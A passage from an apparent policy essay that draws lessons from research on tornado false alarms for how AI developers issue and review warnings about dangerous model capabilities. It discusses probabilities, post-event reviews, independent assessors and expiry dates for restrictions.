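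A tornado warning covers a specific area and period, and forecasters usually know within hours whether a tornado touched down there. About 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States each year, so forecasters can calculate a false-alarm ratio and see whether it improves. An AI warning may concern something a model could do under conditions that never arise, and if a precaution prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. Nobody can calculate a reliable ratio for such warnings, and people may argue about a single warning for years.

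AI developers test their own products, so people may suspect them of exaggerating a danger to promote a model. Few people suspect weather forecasters of this, because they have no stake in selling the storm. The burden of responding also differs. People may have to shelter from a tornado for perhaps half an hour, while an AI tripwire mostly requires the developer itself to spend money or delay its work, sometimes for months. If repeated false alarms lead people to take warnings less seriously, this may happen first on a company's safety committee. Its members see every alarm, including those the public never hears about, and they answer to colleagues who want to release the model.

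The weather studies therefore cannot predict how much trust an AI company would lose after a given number of false alarms. They are more useful as evidence of how people treat a source that is sometimes wrong and what helps them keep listening.

### Practices that preserve trust

Stating probabilities has the best support. Besides the experiments on road salting and costly protection, *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people understood the likelihood of a tornado better, and trusted the warning more, when it included a probability. Colour-coding led to several misunderstandings. Labels such as "High" and "Critical" may cause similar confusion about AI if a developer publishes them without numbers.

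If warnings include probabilities, people also know in advance how often to expect a false alarm. Suppose a developer issues 20 independent warnings and gives each a 10% chance of being right. Even if every estimate is correct, there is a 12% chance that all 20 warnings will prove false (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). Critics could not fairly call that record a failure, but 20 false statements that a model was dangerous would look absurd. However, a developer could avoid ever being proved wrong by always giving low probabilities. It should publish all its estimates so that others can check them against outcomes as they become known.

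Developers should also explain why an alarm did not lead to harm. US forecasters have no regular way of telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. Trainor and colleagues found that people care about the reason. Among those who understood what a false alarm was, most, without being asked, discussed whether the warning had been justified. Some thought it was a sensible response to uncertainty, while others blamed error or even dishonesty. If a developer doesn't explain an alarm, people have to choose between these explanations themselves.

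In June 2026, officials in Wellington, New Zealand, declared an emergency and ordered evacuations because forecasters predicted powerful waves. One buoy recorded a wave of around 10 metres, but the damage on shore was limited, and people asked whether the officials had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) reply in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* that forecasters were right about the waves but could not be sure of the local effects. They recommend public reviews after each event, like those California requires, which set out what happened, what officials decided and how well it worked. They would also involve communities in setting warning thresholds, so that people help choose how cautious the system should be before a false alarm occurs.

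There is less evidence that explanations work than that probabilities do. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness can reduce scepticism, but Bolton and Katok found little sign that explaining how a recommendation was calculated could replace giving the probability. Unlike such an explanation, a review after the event adds new facts. An AI developer could report whether later tests showed that the model lacked the ability or whether its safeguards had blocked real attempts, findings that would have opposite implications for the next model.

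Matching the response to the confidence behind it limits both the expense and the embarrassment of being wrong. The swine flu campaign is the clearest example. If officials had stored the vaccine and waited, the false alarm would have wasted money but caused no paralysis. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 fit the company's doubts better, because it could widen access as evidence arrived. People also seem able to accept graded precautions. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, players in all three groups offered more for protection as the stated probability rose.

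Independent assessors offer the most direct answer to the charge that developers raise alarms out of self-interest. METR sells no model, takes no payment from the companies it assesses and, as Moody notes, refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. When it agrees with a developer's alarm, critics can't easily dismiss the alarm as marketing. Independence also matters when a developer reports no problems. Painter worries that companies could publish detailed evaluations that no qualified outsider reads. A company might present a few exploratory tests as if they had established the limit of a model's ability, and nobody would point out that they hadn't.

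No experiment has shown how much outside review increases trust in AI warnings. The nearest evidence is that people who trusted their local weather providers more believed that false alarms were rarer, whatever the true ratio was. People may therefore judge a source's mistakes less harshly when they trust it. This helps an honest assessor keep its credibility after a false alarm, but it could also protect a careless assessor with a good reputation.

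Expiry dates have the least direct evidence. Every tornado warning has one, and people can leave their shelter when it passes. The swine flu campaign had no agreed point for reconsidering, and it continued for months after the virus had failed to spread. For an AI developer, the end date and exit test already suggested for temporary restrictions could also protect its reputation. A developer that lifts a restriction on schedule keeps its promise, whereas one that lifts an indefinite restriction would appear to be backing down. For a danger that could be irreversible, the date should require a new decision rather than end the restriction automatically, because otherwise a developer could remove a safeguard by failing to run the test.
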